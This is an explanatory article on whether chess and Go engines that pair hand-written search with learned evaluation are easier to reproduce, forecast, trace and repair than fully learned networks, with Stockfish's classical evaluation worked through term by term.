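# Are game engines that combine search with learned evaluation more predictable and auditable than fully learned ones?

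## What are hand-crafted, hybrid and fully learned game engines?

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Most strong engines combine an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking ahead, with a search, which tries sequences of moves and combines the scores of the positions they reach. In a hand-crafted engine, people write both parts. A hybrid engine keeps a hand-written search but takes its scores from a neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical settings come from training on examples. A search-free network takes in a position and outputs a choice of move, with no search program around it. Writers often call this design "fully learned" or "end-to-end".

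All three kinds of engine play the same games by the same rules, and every game has a clear result. This makes them convenient for testing the wider claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made of separate parts with known jobs is easier to predict, and to check afterwards, than a single trained network.

### Evaluation

No computer can follow every line of a chess game to its end. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026), puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. An engine therefore has to stop partway along a line and estimate which side has the better position.

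The traditional estimate is a weighted sum:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each f measures one feature of it, and each c is the weight of that feature. Suppose a program counts 100 points for an extra pawn and 4 points for each extra move available. A side that is a pawn ahead but has ten fewer moves than its opponent scores 100 − 40 = 60. Real engines use many more features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists those of Stockfish 8, a leading open-source chess engine of the time, including piece values, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

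A sum of this kind doesn't account for the moves that come next. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the piece count overstates White's advantage by a queen until Black recaptures. Engines therefore play out pending captures before they apply the formula, a step called quiescence search.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In an example position, White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the resulting positions from White's side, giving 3 and 6 after A, and 2 and 9 after B.

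Black chooses the reply, so White can't count on getting the 9. Black will answer A with the move that leads to 3 and B with the move that leads to 2. White should therefore play A, and the starting position is worth 3. Minimax applies this reasoning at any depth, taking the highest value on one's own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. The search also returns the line of moves that produced the value, here A and the reply that leads to 3. Chess programmers call this line the principal variation.

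Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has searched A, White is sure of at least 3. The program then searches B and finds that Black's first reply leads to 2. B is now worth at most 2, so the program skips the fourth position, because no score there could make White prefer B to A. The method is named after the two bounds the program tracks. Alpha is the score one side can already guarantee, and beta is the limit the other side can enforce.

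The saving grows quickly with depth. With w moves in every position and a depth of d, minimax scores wᵈ final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta scores only about the square root of that number. Plaat gives the exact number as w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1. For ten moves and a depth of six, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million. In that case, a program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

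The best case depends on trying good moves first. If the program had started with B in the small example, it would have had to score all four positions. Engines find a good order by running a series of shallow searches before the deep one. In strong programs, the first move tried is the best one at more than 90% of nodes (the positions the search examines).

Alpha-beta never changes the minimax answer, but working engines add shortcuts that can. Null-move pruning, for example, lets a side pass its turn in the search. If that side's position is still good enough, the program drops the branch, since a real move is assumed to be at least as good. Silver and colleagues explain that this assumption fails when having to move is a disadvantage, and that Stockfish relied on simple rules of thumb to recognise such positions.

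### Monte Carlo tree search

This approach worked poorly in Go. A Go position has about 200 possible moves, compared with roughly 35 in the middle of a chess game, and nobody had found a quick formula that scored Go positions well. In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such formula.

The program builds its tree one position at a time, and each pass through the tree adds a visit to the positions along the way. A pass has four steps:

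1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves by a rule that favours good results so far and also gives some weight to moves with few visits.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. In the original method, it plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position on the path.

Plaat gives an example of four passes through a tiny tree with two first moves, a and b. The first pass tries a and ends in a win, and the second tries b and ends in a loss. The third and fourth passes return to a, which has the better record, and both end in wins. Move a now has three visits and b has one, so the program plays a. It chooses the move with the most visits because a high winning rate may come from only a few passes, whereas a move gets many visits only if its results stay good.

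Monte Carlo tree search averages the results below a move, while minimax passes a single score up the tree. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits neural networks because the errors in their scores tend to cancel in a large average, whereas minimax can pass the largest error up to the root. The argument is plausible but not decisive, since Stockfish later became much stronger with a neural network inside an alpha-beta search, which is a form of minimax.

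### Policy and value

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the random games of the third step with a neural network. The network takes a position s and gives two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for each move, and the value v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses the policy to direct visits towards promising moves, and uses the value in place of the result of a random game.

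Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero for chess, splits the value into the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest conversion to a single number in the project's *Alphazero Primer* subtracts the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, so a position with a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing has a value of 0.3.

Both outputs come from self-play. AlphaZero began with random settings and played 44 million games of chess against itself, with 800 passes of tree search for each move. After each batch of positions, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

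l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted value v and the actual result z. The second is smallest when the policy p matches π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The third penalizes very large settings θ. Leela's training works the same way, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one of its networks. The policy is therefore a compressed imitation of earlier searches, even when it is later run without search.

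### The Elo scale

Comparisons between engines usually come in Elo points. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has R(B), A's expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers played a new neural evaluation against their hand-written one in 60,000 games. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 points.

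Human ratings range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the best, but a rating has meaning only within the group of players that produced it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered one chess network on the website Lichess and obtained a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. This gap of nearly 600 points is a good reason not to compare ratings from different sources directly.

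### One example of each design

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the classic hand-crafted engine. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes an evaluation function that recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values. The team created or tuned the large majority of them by hand and used automated analysis in two cases. The machine ran an alpha-beta search on 480 special chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about twelve single moves, and it searched promising lines more deeply. Stockfish, which runs on ordinary computers, had the same basic design until 2020.

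Hybrid engines come in two forms. Current Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but it scores positions with an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network". One move changes only a small part of the board, so the program recalculates only parts of the network, which keeps the evaluation fast enough for an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a far larger and slower network. AlphaZero, which Leela is based on, searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the hand-crafted Stockfish of 2017 searched 70 million.

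Leela becomes an example of the third design, the fully learned engine, when its tree search is switched off and it plays the legal move with the highest policy probability. It is still a strong player. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions a Lichess program of this kind rated above 2600 in fast games, and places it clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) puts a newer Leela network at grandmaster level on its policy alone. The paper's own match against a person is weak evidence for that, because it consisted of five wins over a single player rated above 2100.

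The search's contribution is easier to measure, because the same network can play with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues rated one Leela network at 2292 when it used only its policy and at 2858 with 400 passes of tree search. The search alone accounts for the 566-point difference. Networks have improved since, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for the policy of a recent Leela network, based on a tournament that they tied to the earlier scale.

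The same two papers also test an intermediate case, in which a short program tries each legal move, uses the network to evaluate the resulting position, and plays the move with the best value. Monroe and colleagues obtained a rating of 2466 this way, about 90 points more than with the policy, but the method needs about twenty network evaluations per move. Its hand-written loop looks one move ahead, which makes it close to a hybrid, although most authors call it "searchless".

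### Where AlphaZero belongs

People often mistakenly call AlphaZero fully learned because Silver and colleagues say that it learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no chess knowledge except the rules. That is a fair description of how it learned to evaluate positions, since nobody programmed in the value of a pawn.

People wrote AlphaZero's search program and gave it the exact rules of each game. The search uses those rules to work out the position after every move, detect the end of a game and score it. The designers also arranged the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board. AlphaZero is therefore a hybrid by architecture, and the hand-written search makes it a good deal stronger. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy alone rated 1777, against 2470 with 400 passes of search.

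The designs form a range, with Deep Blue at one end and a policy network playing alone at the other.

| Engine | Rules | Search | Evaluation | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Hand-written | Alpha-beta, hand-written | Hand-written | Very little; people set most weights |
| Stockfish before 2020 | Hand-written | Alpha-beta, hand-written | Hand-written | Test games, used to tune weights |
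| Stockfish 19 | Hand-written | Alpha-beta, hand-written | Learned (NNUE) | Positions scored by a Leela network |
| AlphaGo | Hand-written | Monte Carlo, hand-written | Learned | Human games and self-play |
| AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | Hand-written | Monte Carlo, hand-written | Learned (policy and value) | Self-play with search |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Hand-written | One-move loop only | Learned | Positions from human games, scored by Stockfish 16 |
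| Leela's policy alone | Hand-written filter for illegal moves | None | Learned policy | Self-play with search |

Even the last engine needs a little hand-written code to remove illegal moves from the network's list. Engines also train on data from engines of other designs. Stockfish learns from Leela, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish, so an engine that runs without search may get most of its skill from one that searches.

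### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 4–2 in February 1996. Its makers judged the search good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function. In May 1997 the improved machine won the rematch 3.5–2.5. Hand-crafted engines then dominated computer chess for two decades.

The change began in Go in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Specialists had thought such a win was at least ten years away. In 2017, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi. It won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish 8. These results cannot show which part of AlphaZero made it stronger, because the two programs differed in evaluation, search and hardware.

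Shogi programmers introduced NNUE in 2018, and Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. The 60,000-game test described above is the cleaner experiment, since both sides used alpha-beta search and only the evaluation changed. The first networks still owed much to hand-written chess knowledge, because they learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used it. Stockfish 12, released later in 2020, was the first version to use a network by default, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation in 2024.

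Since then the two kinds of hybrid have grown closer. Stockfish 18's networks were trained on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. Leela adopted a new network design and beat Stockfish in several online tournaments, including the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's eleventh cup. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026, according to the build stamp in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). It has a single network, trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

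## What would it mean to predict or audit an engine?

The words "predictable" and "auditable" each cover more than one ability. An engine may give the same move on every run even though nobody could have predicted that move or can explain it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky list transparency, auditability and predictability as separate requirements for programs that take over socially important decisions. They imagine a bank whose lending program turns down black applicants even though it never receives their race. An auditor who can inspect the program might find that it relies on applicants' addresses. That would explain past refusals, but an applicant who wants to know the outcome before applying needs a prediction.

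For game engines, four abilities need separate tests.

| Ability | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Getting the same decision again | Run the engine twice with the same position and settings, and compare the moves, scores and node counts |
| Forecasting | Knowing in advance what the engine will do | Write down a prediction before the engine runs, and count how often such predictions come true |
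| Tracing | Finding what caused a decision | Change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes as expected |
| Repairing | Removing a fault | Change the engine, try it on new positions of the same kind, and play enough games to detect any loss of strength |

Auditing an engine mainly means tracing how it reached a decision. The auditor also checks the decision against a stated requirement and, if it fails, finds the part at fault, which is the first step in repairing the engine.

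### Reproducing a decision

A program that starts from the same state and carries out the same steps in the same order gives the same output. An engine repeats its steps exactly if it starts from the same state, runs on a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and stops after a fixed number of nodes. With a time limit it doesn't, because the computer's speed varies slightly and the search stops at a different point each time.

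A learned evaluation can be just as repeatable as a hand-written one. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) uses a modified Stockfish 15 in one of its computer speed tests. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the program searches to a fixed depth on one thread, using the hand-written evaluation for some positions and the neural network for others. The test then checks both sets of output against a list of expected answers. The network does most of its arithmetic with whole numbers, and their sums are the same in any order.

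Using several threads makes the search faster but less repeatable. The threads share a table of positions already searched. If one thread stores a score just before another reaches the same position, the second thread can use that score and skip the work. On the next run, the second thread may arrive first and search the position itself. The two runs then examine different trees, and SPEC warns that there is no limit to how much they can differ. In one example from the forum discussion *stockfish different evaluation values*, Stockfish 9 searched the same position twice with two threads and chose two different moves. It scored them at −0.52 and −0.50 pawns, so the choice hardly mattered.

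Peter Österlund, who wrote the chess engine Texel, measured how much playing strength it lost when he removed this effect. In the forum thread *Crafty 25.6 search stability* (2020), he describes a version in which the threads take turns using the shared table in a fixed order. With four threads, this version reported the same line of play and node count on every run, but the threads spent much of their time waiting. Adding a second thread normally made Texel 82 Elo points stronger, but only 19 points stronger in the repeatable version. Österlund concluded that the method wasn't useful in practice.

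Rounding causes a further problem for neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the same input can give slightly different results when different routines do the calculation.

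In large language models (LLMs), the order changes mainly because the number of requests a server handles together keeps changing. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this explanation in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and rejects the common one that parallel processors simply finish in an unpredictable order. Engines such as Leela also send positions to the GPU in groups, so something similar can happen when several search threads fill those groups. The test settings of KataGo, an open-source Go engine built on AlphaZero's method, suggest what repeatability requires: one search thread, a fixed random seed, no low-precision arithmetic and no random choices in the network evaluation.

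Rounding can also affect a search-free network on a GPU, but a small difference has less chance to grow. The network makes one pass, so its move changes only if the top two choices are almost tied. In a search, a small difference can send later visits to another part of the tree.

Exact repetition is a weak guarantee. In the forum thread *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), a programmer called "syzygy" described single-threaded search as having "a kind of fake determinism". Changing the size of the stored table, or the arbitrary numbers the engine uses to label positions, can change the move. An auditor therefore needs a record of all the settings as well as the program and the position.

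Repetition still helps find faults. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes, on his web page *Computer Chess*, wildly high scores that the engine Deep Fritz 10 gave in an endgame. The main examples appeared fairly often with two or more processor cores and never with one. Regan could therefore attribute the scores to the interaction between the threads and the stored positions, and rule out the evaluation function.

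### Forecasting moves

A well-known argument holds that people can't predict every move of an engine that plays better than they do. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move in every position. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the programmers couldn't have made all its moves predictable by storing a good move for every position, because there are too many positions and an engine limited to its programmers' own choices would have played no better than they did.

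Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict them could also make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

The argument holds for a person working unaided who tries to predict every move. Yampolskiy accepts that it doesn't rule out good statistical forecasts. A club player can predict most recaptures and still lose to the engine, because a few difficult moves decide the game. The limit also disappears in very simple games. Anyone who knows perfect play at noughts and crosses can predict a perfect opponent's moves, except for which of several equally good moves it will choose.

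The claim that a person can't predict the exact moves of a stronger player doesn't apply to someone with a copy of the engine. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website about AI safety, limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid". A reader points out in a comment there that someone could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. If an engine is repeatable, running a second copy on the same settings gives the move in advance. This is consistent with the claim because the person and the copy together play as well as the engine. But the prediction takes as much computation as the original decision, and it needn't give the person any understanding of the move.

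The argument applies equally to any engine that plays better than the person making the forecast, whether it is hand-crafted, a hybrid or a search-free network. If anything, it counts slightly against search, because adding search to a network makes it stronger, so fewer people can match it.

One engine can also be used to predict another's moves. Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the chess engine Komodo, wrote a similarity test called "sim" that gives two engines the same positions and counts how often they choose the same move. The version distributed in FireFather's *sim03* uses 2,000 positions from random games. The test is mainly meant to find engines that may have copied one another.

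The cut-offs roughly indicate how often engines normally agree. The Chess Programming Wiki treats a match above 65% as high, and as a reason to look for shared ideas, similar tuning or copied code. SCCT (2023), an engine-testing site, planned to rate engines that matched one another on less than 70% or 75% of positions in a later version of the test. A 75% match in that version corresponds to about 68% in Dailey's. Engines with separate origins therefore usually disagree on more than a third of the test positions.

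This understates how well one engine predicts another in a real game. The test uses quiet positions with several reasonable moves, and leaves out many of the obvious captures and forced replies that any competent engine would find. Engines that look further ahead may also choose the same move despite different evaluations. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder reduced this effect by limiting over a hundred engines to a depth of one, then repeated the comparison with 160,000 positions, about twenty times as many as before.

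How often two engines choose the same move can't easily show whether learned engines are harder to predict. Two NNUE engines may agree because they share code or training positions, which has little to do with whether their evaluations are learned. Engines that agree on most moves may also make different mistakes.

### Forecasting results and failures

People can often forecast who will win a game without knowing the moves in advance. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to an airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict the turns, because the driver knows the way and wants to get there.

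A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows the difference between predicting an engine's moves and predicting its results. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is identical for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play much worse. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that the observer missed a good reason to play it, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

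The forecast of a win must therefore rest on something besides the move probabilities. Yudkowsky says it rests on knowledge of the player's goal and ability. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that there is nothing strange about this, since a thermostat's owner can likewise predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The commenter added that a good track record is enough for such a prediction, even if nobody knows how the system works.

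An Elo rating forecasts match scores from past games alone, so it works for a search-free network as well as for Stockfish. Arbital's article describes another source of confidence. Deep Blue's programmers could see how it searched the game tree, so they had reason to believe it would try to win. Knowing how an engine searches could help most in situations unlike its past games, where ratings are least reliable.

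Even within one group of players, ratings depend on the time limit and the opening positions, according to Stockfish's FAQ page. Top engines draw almost every game against one another from balanced positions, so testers often start from positions that favour one side. A match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, but it corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points.

Predicting an engine's failures is different from predicting its results. An engine that wins 99 games out of 100 has predictable results, but its win rate doesn't show which game it will lose. The argument about stronger players doesn't settle whether failures can be predicted, because someone may learn that an engine mishandles a certain kind of position without being able to play the rest of the game as well as the engine does. Some failures are also easy to recognise, such as a missed checkmate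 in three moves.

A programmer who knows how an engine searches can predict some kinds of failure, but would still need to run the engine to find the positions where they happen. For example, Stockfish discards more than 90% of possible moves and, according to its FAQ page, therefore misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth. Testers can also look for contradictions, such as different scores for two equivalent positions, without knowing which score is right.

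Other failures can be ruled out in advance. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do but knows that it won't knock the board over. Similarly, the hand-written rules stop an engine from playing illegal moves, as does the filter on a search-free network's output.

### Tracing a decision and repairing a fault

A move that nobody predicted can still be explained afterward, and Yampolskiy treats unpredictability and unexplainability as related but separate problems. An explanation counts as tracing a move only if it identifies something that affected the engine's choice.

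The earlier minimax example shows how to test this. White rejected move B because one of Black's replies scored 2, while move A guaranteed 3. If an auditor changes the 2 to a 5, B becomes worth 5 and White plays it, which confirms the explanation. If the auditor instead raises the 9 after Black's other reply to 20, White still plays A, because Black would choose the reply that scores 2.

After tracing a decision to a score, an auditor may still want to know why the evaluation function gave that score. The auditor can examine the terms and weights of a weighted sum, but has to look for causes among a neural network's internal calculations. An auditor can therefore trace a hybrid engine's search without answering the harder question of why it evaluated a position as it did.

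Confirming that a repair works requires further evidence, because a change that corrects one move may not help in similar positions or may weaken the engine elsewhere. Stockfish's developers say that accurate comparisons at their level typically take tens of thousands of games. Repeatable searches help locate a fault, but replaying the same game adds no evidence that a change works.

### Why comparisons between designs are difficult

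The strongest engines usually differ from weaker ones in several ways at once. A comparison between Deep Blue and Leela, for example, can't show what learning alone does to predictability. At least six other differences can affect the result:

- Playing strength changes how well people can forecast an engine's moves, and how often it makes visible mistakes.
- Alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search can fail in different ways.
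- Search budgets are hard to match, because a node in one engine and a visit in another involve different amounts of work.
- Leela needs a GPU and Stockfish doesn't, which affects repeatability.
- Engines may share training data, so their agreement may say little about their designs.
- Popular engines attract more testers, who may find more faults even if the engine has fewer.

The most useful experiments change one thing at a time, as in Stockfish's 60,000-game test and the trials of one network with and without search. Even then, the two versions differ in strength. Husna and Müller (2024) examined how network training and the amount of search each affected KataGo's ability to play Go endgame puzzles perfectly. Another program could calculate the exact answers, so the researchers could count KataGo's errors without relying on a stronger engine's evaluations.

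## How much of a hand-crafted engine can a person understand?

A hand-crafted engine should be the easiest kind to audit, because people wrote its rules and named every term. Stockfish's old evaluation function is a good test because its code is public and the program had a command that printed how it reached a score. The developers call it the "classical" evaluation to distinguish it from the NNUE that replaced it.

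### How the classical evaluation works

The classical evaluation computes about a dozen terms for White and subtracts the same terms for Black. *Chess*, a set of university teaching notes (Cafiero, 2026), prints the middlegame sum as eleven short lines of code. Most of these lines compute one term and subtract the same term with the colours swapped.

Most terms have two values, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, because a feature can matter more at one stage than at the other. A 2022 copy of Stockfish's evaluation code values a pawn in the endgame at 208 units. For a knight on an outpost (an advanced square that a pawn protects and no enemy pawn can attack), the code adds 54 units in the middlegame and 34 in the endgame. For a king with no pawns on its side of the board, it subtracts 19 units in the middlegame and 97 in the endgame.

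The program adds up all the middlegame values to get M and all the endgame values to get E. It then blends them:

score = [p · M + (128 − p) · E · s/64] / 128

The phase p runs from 128, when most pieces are still on the board, down to 0. It depends on N, the total value of both sides' pieces without the pawns:

p = 128 · (N − 3,915) / (15,258 − 3,915)

If N lies outside the two limits, the program uses the nearer limit. To calculate N, Stockfish counts a knight as 781, a bishop as 825, a rook as 1,276 and a queen as 2,538. When each side has two rooks and no other pieces, p is 13, so the endgame values determine most of the score.

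The scale factor s is normally 64, which leaves E unchanged. The program lowers it in endgames that are hard to win. For example, s is 22 when each side has one bishop, the bishops stand on opposite colours, and the stronger side has one passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop). With s at 22, the program counts only about a third of the endgame advantage.

### One position, term by term

*Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (Sobczyk, 2021) gives the printed breakdown for a position at move 40 with Black to play. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. Black has six pawns and White five. The table shows White's score minus Black's, in pawns.

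| Term | What it measures | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Piece values, adjusted for the square each piece stands on | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | Pawn structure | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | Outposts, distance from the king | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | The same, and pawns in the bishop's way | −0.17 | −0.26 |
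| Rooks | Open files, rooks shut in by their own king | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | Exposure to pins and discovered attacks | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | Useful squares each piece can reach | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | Shelter, and attackers near the king | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | How far they have come, and whether the path is clear | −0.79 | −0.82 |
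| Space | Safe squares behind one's own central pawns | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | Whether the leading side can make progress | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| **Total** | | **−1.03** | **−2.14** |

The pieces add up to N = 15,042, which gives a phase of 125. The total for the endgame already includes the scale factor, so the blend is

(125 × −1.03 + 3 × −2.14) / 128 = −1.06

The program then rounds the value towards zero to a multiple of 16 units and prints a score of −1.00. According to the classical evaluation, Black is a pawn ahead.

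Someone who knows chess can trace many of these numbers to the position on the board. The queens row comes from a single rule. White has a rook on g2 and Black has a queen on g6, with only a white pawn between them, so the engine penalizes Black for a possible discovered attack. Moving the queen off the g-file should remove the penalty, and an auditor can check by running the command again. The passed-pawn row comes from Black's pawns on b5 and h4, which no white pawn can stop. The Stockfish Evaluation Guide, a website, has offered the same kind of inspection in a browser since April 2017. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a visitor enters a position and opens each term to see its subterms.

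No search-free network comes with a breakdown like this, but by 2021 the breakdown no longer explained how Stockfish scored this position. The same printout gives the neural network's score as +1.54 and the engine's final score, after some scaling, as +2.38. The hand-crafted evaluation and the neural network disagreed about which side was better, and one position can't show which was right. Pálsson (2024) compared the two more generally in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*.

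### Where the weights came from

People chose the terms in Stockfish's classical evaluation, but they didn't choose all the numbers. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the terms as chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and then tested and tuned on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays test games.

Fishtest tunes weights using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Suppose the outpost bonus is 54 and the bonus for attacking a bishop is 82. Fishtest makes one version with 56 and 80 and another with 52 and 84, and the two play each other. If the first version wins, both weights move a little towards 56 and 80. One result doesn't show which of the changes helped. Over many thousands of games with new random changes, the helpful ones tend to add up and the useless ones tend to cancel out.

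The method looks for weights that win games together, without trying to make each one an accurate measure of what it is named after. In the 2022 code, a knight or bishop earns 103 units in the middlegame for attacking a rook but only 81 for attacking a queen. Chess books would put these the other way round, and no comment in the code explains the numbers. Another term may make up the difference, or the search may deal with most attacks on a queen before the evaluation scores them. The gap is only about a tenth of a pawn, so it may also be noise.

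A non-zero weight doesn't prove that a term is useful either. In the forum discussion *Imbalance*, xr_a_y reported that terms like Stockfish's imbalance scores took very long to tune and gained almost no Elo. Another engine author, jdart, had special rules for imbalances and replied that the tuner set them to non-zero values, "so it thinks they have some value", but didn't know how much Elo they added.

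Someone in the thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit* asked why the limits in the phase formula were 15,258 and 3,915. Antoine Houdayer answered that there was no real reason. The developers accept a change if it gains Elo, and since the limits affect nearly every part of the evaluation, changing them would probably make a well-tuned engine worse. Houdayer added that the piece values in the phase formula are separate from the ones that score material. A person who looks up a knight's value in the code will therefore find two values, only one of which directly affects the material score.

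### Terms that affect one another

A weighted sum is easy to read if each term stands alone, but several terms in the classical evaluation don't. For king safety, the program first computes a danger number D from more than a dozen inputs, including possible checks, weak squares near the king and the absence of an enemy queen. If D is above 100, the program subtracts D²/4096 from the middlegame value.

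Because D is squared, the same threat can lower the defender's score by very different amounts. A rook check from a safe square adds 1,071 to D. If everything else in D adds up to zero, the check lowers the score by 280 units, or 1.3 pawns. If D was already 1,000, the same check lowers it by a further 803 units, or 3.9 pawns. An auditor can't tell what a rook check is worth without knowing everything else on that side of the board.

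Mobility is one of the inputs to D, so the program counts it twice. According to the table in the worked example, removing White's lead in mobility would change the middlegame total from −1.03 to −1.86. The true change could be larger, because removing the lead also affects the king safety row. The Chess Programming Wiki warns that such hidden dependencies can make an evaluation function hard to maintain.

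The engine doesn't always count every term. If material, imbalance and pawn structure already put one side far ahead, it saves time by skipping the other terms, apart from a final adjustment for winning chances. After scoring king safety and passed pawns, it checks again and may skip threats and space. The cut-off depends partly on the search's latest score for the move it is considering, so the same position can get different scores at different moments in a game. The print command sets that search score to zero, which lowers the cut-off, so the breakdown can leave out terms that the engine counted during play.

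The evaluation also doesn't score positions that the search never reaches. Stockfish discards most moves using hand-written pruning rules, many of which compare a position's score with what the side to move can already get elsewhere. If one badly tuned term makes a position look hopeless, the search may drop the line that would have shown otherwise. Each pruning rule is a few lines long and easy to read, but its effect on a particular move depends on thousands or millions of scores that nobody can work out by reading the code.

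### A quarter of the code for two Elo points

Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation in July 2023. *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the code made up roughly a quarter of the program and that the developers had left it unchanged since the neural network arrived. They had hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it hadn't. By then, the engine used it only to score positions in which one side was far ahead, where speed mattered more than accuracy. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the estimated loss from deleting it was between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points.

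By then the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a passage from the developers' wiki quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. With a gap that size, the weaker side scores about 19% of the available points.

In the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023), a programmer called amchess objected to the removal. amchess argued that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched those in strategy books, while the network was a "blackbox" with thousands of unknown factors. amchess added that people could compare the two evaluations' scores to learn where the network departed from human ideas. They could also switch off the old evaluation's factors one at a time, as amchess's own engine, ShashChess, did to imitate weaker human players.

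Stockfish's classical evaluation made it easy to switch off a factor and test its causal effect on play. Counting only a dozen factors understates the evaluation's complexity, though, because each factor stands for many numbers. Mobility alone has 132, a pair for every number of squares that a knight, bishop, rook or queen can reach. The tuner also set the other weights with mobility included, so they may not suit an engine with mobility switched off. That engine may play unlike a human who ignores mobility.

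### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue's evaluation function was far bigger. Its roughly 8,000 patterns form about 32 million pairs, so nobody could have checked by hand how each pattern behaved alongside every other. Campbell and colleagues explain that software also recalculated the patterns' values before each search, to suit the position on the board, and loaded them into the chess chips. To explain a move from the 1997 match, an auditor would therefore need the values Deep Blue used for that move.

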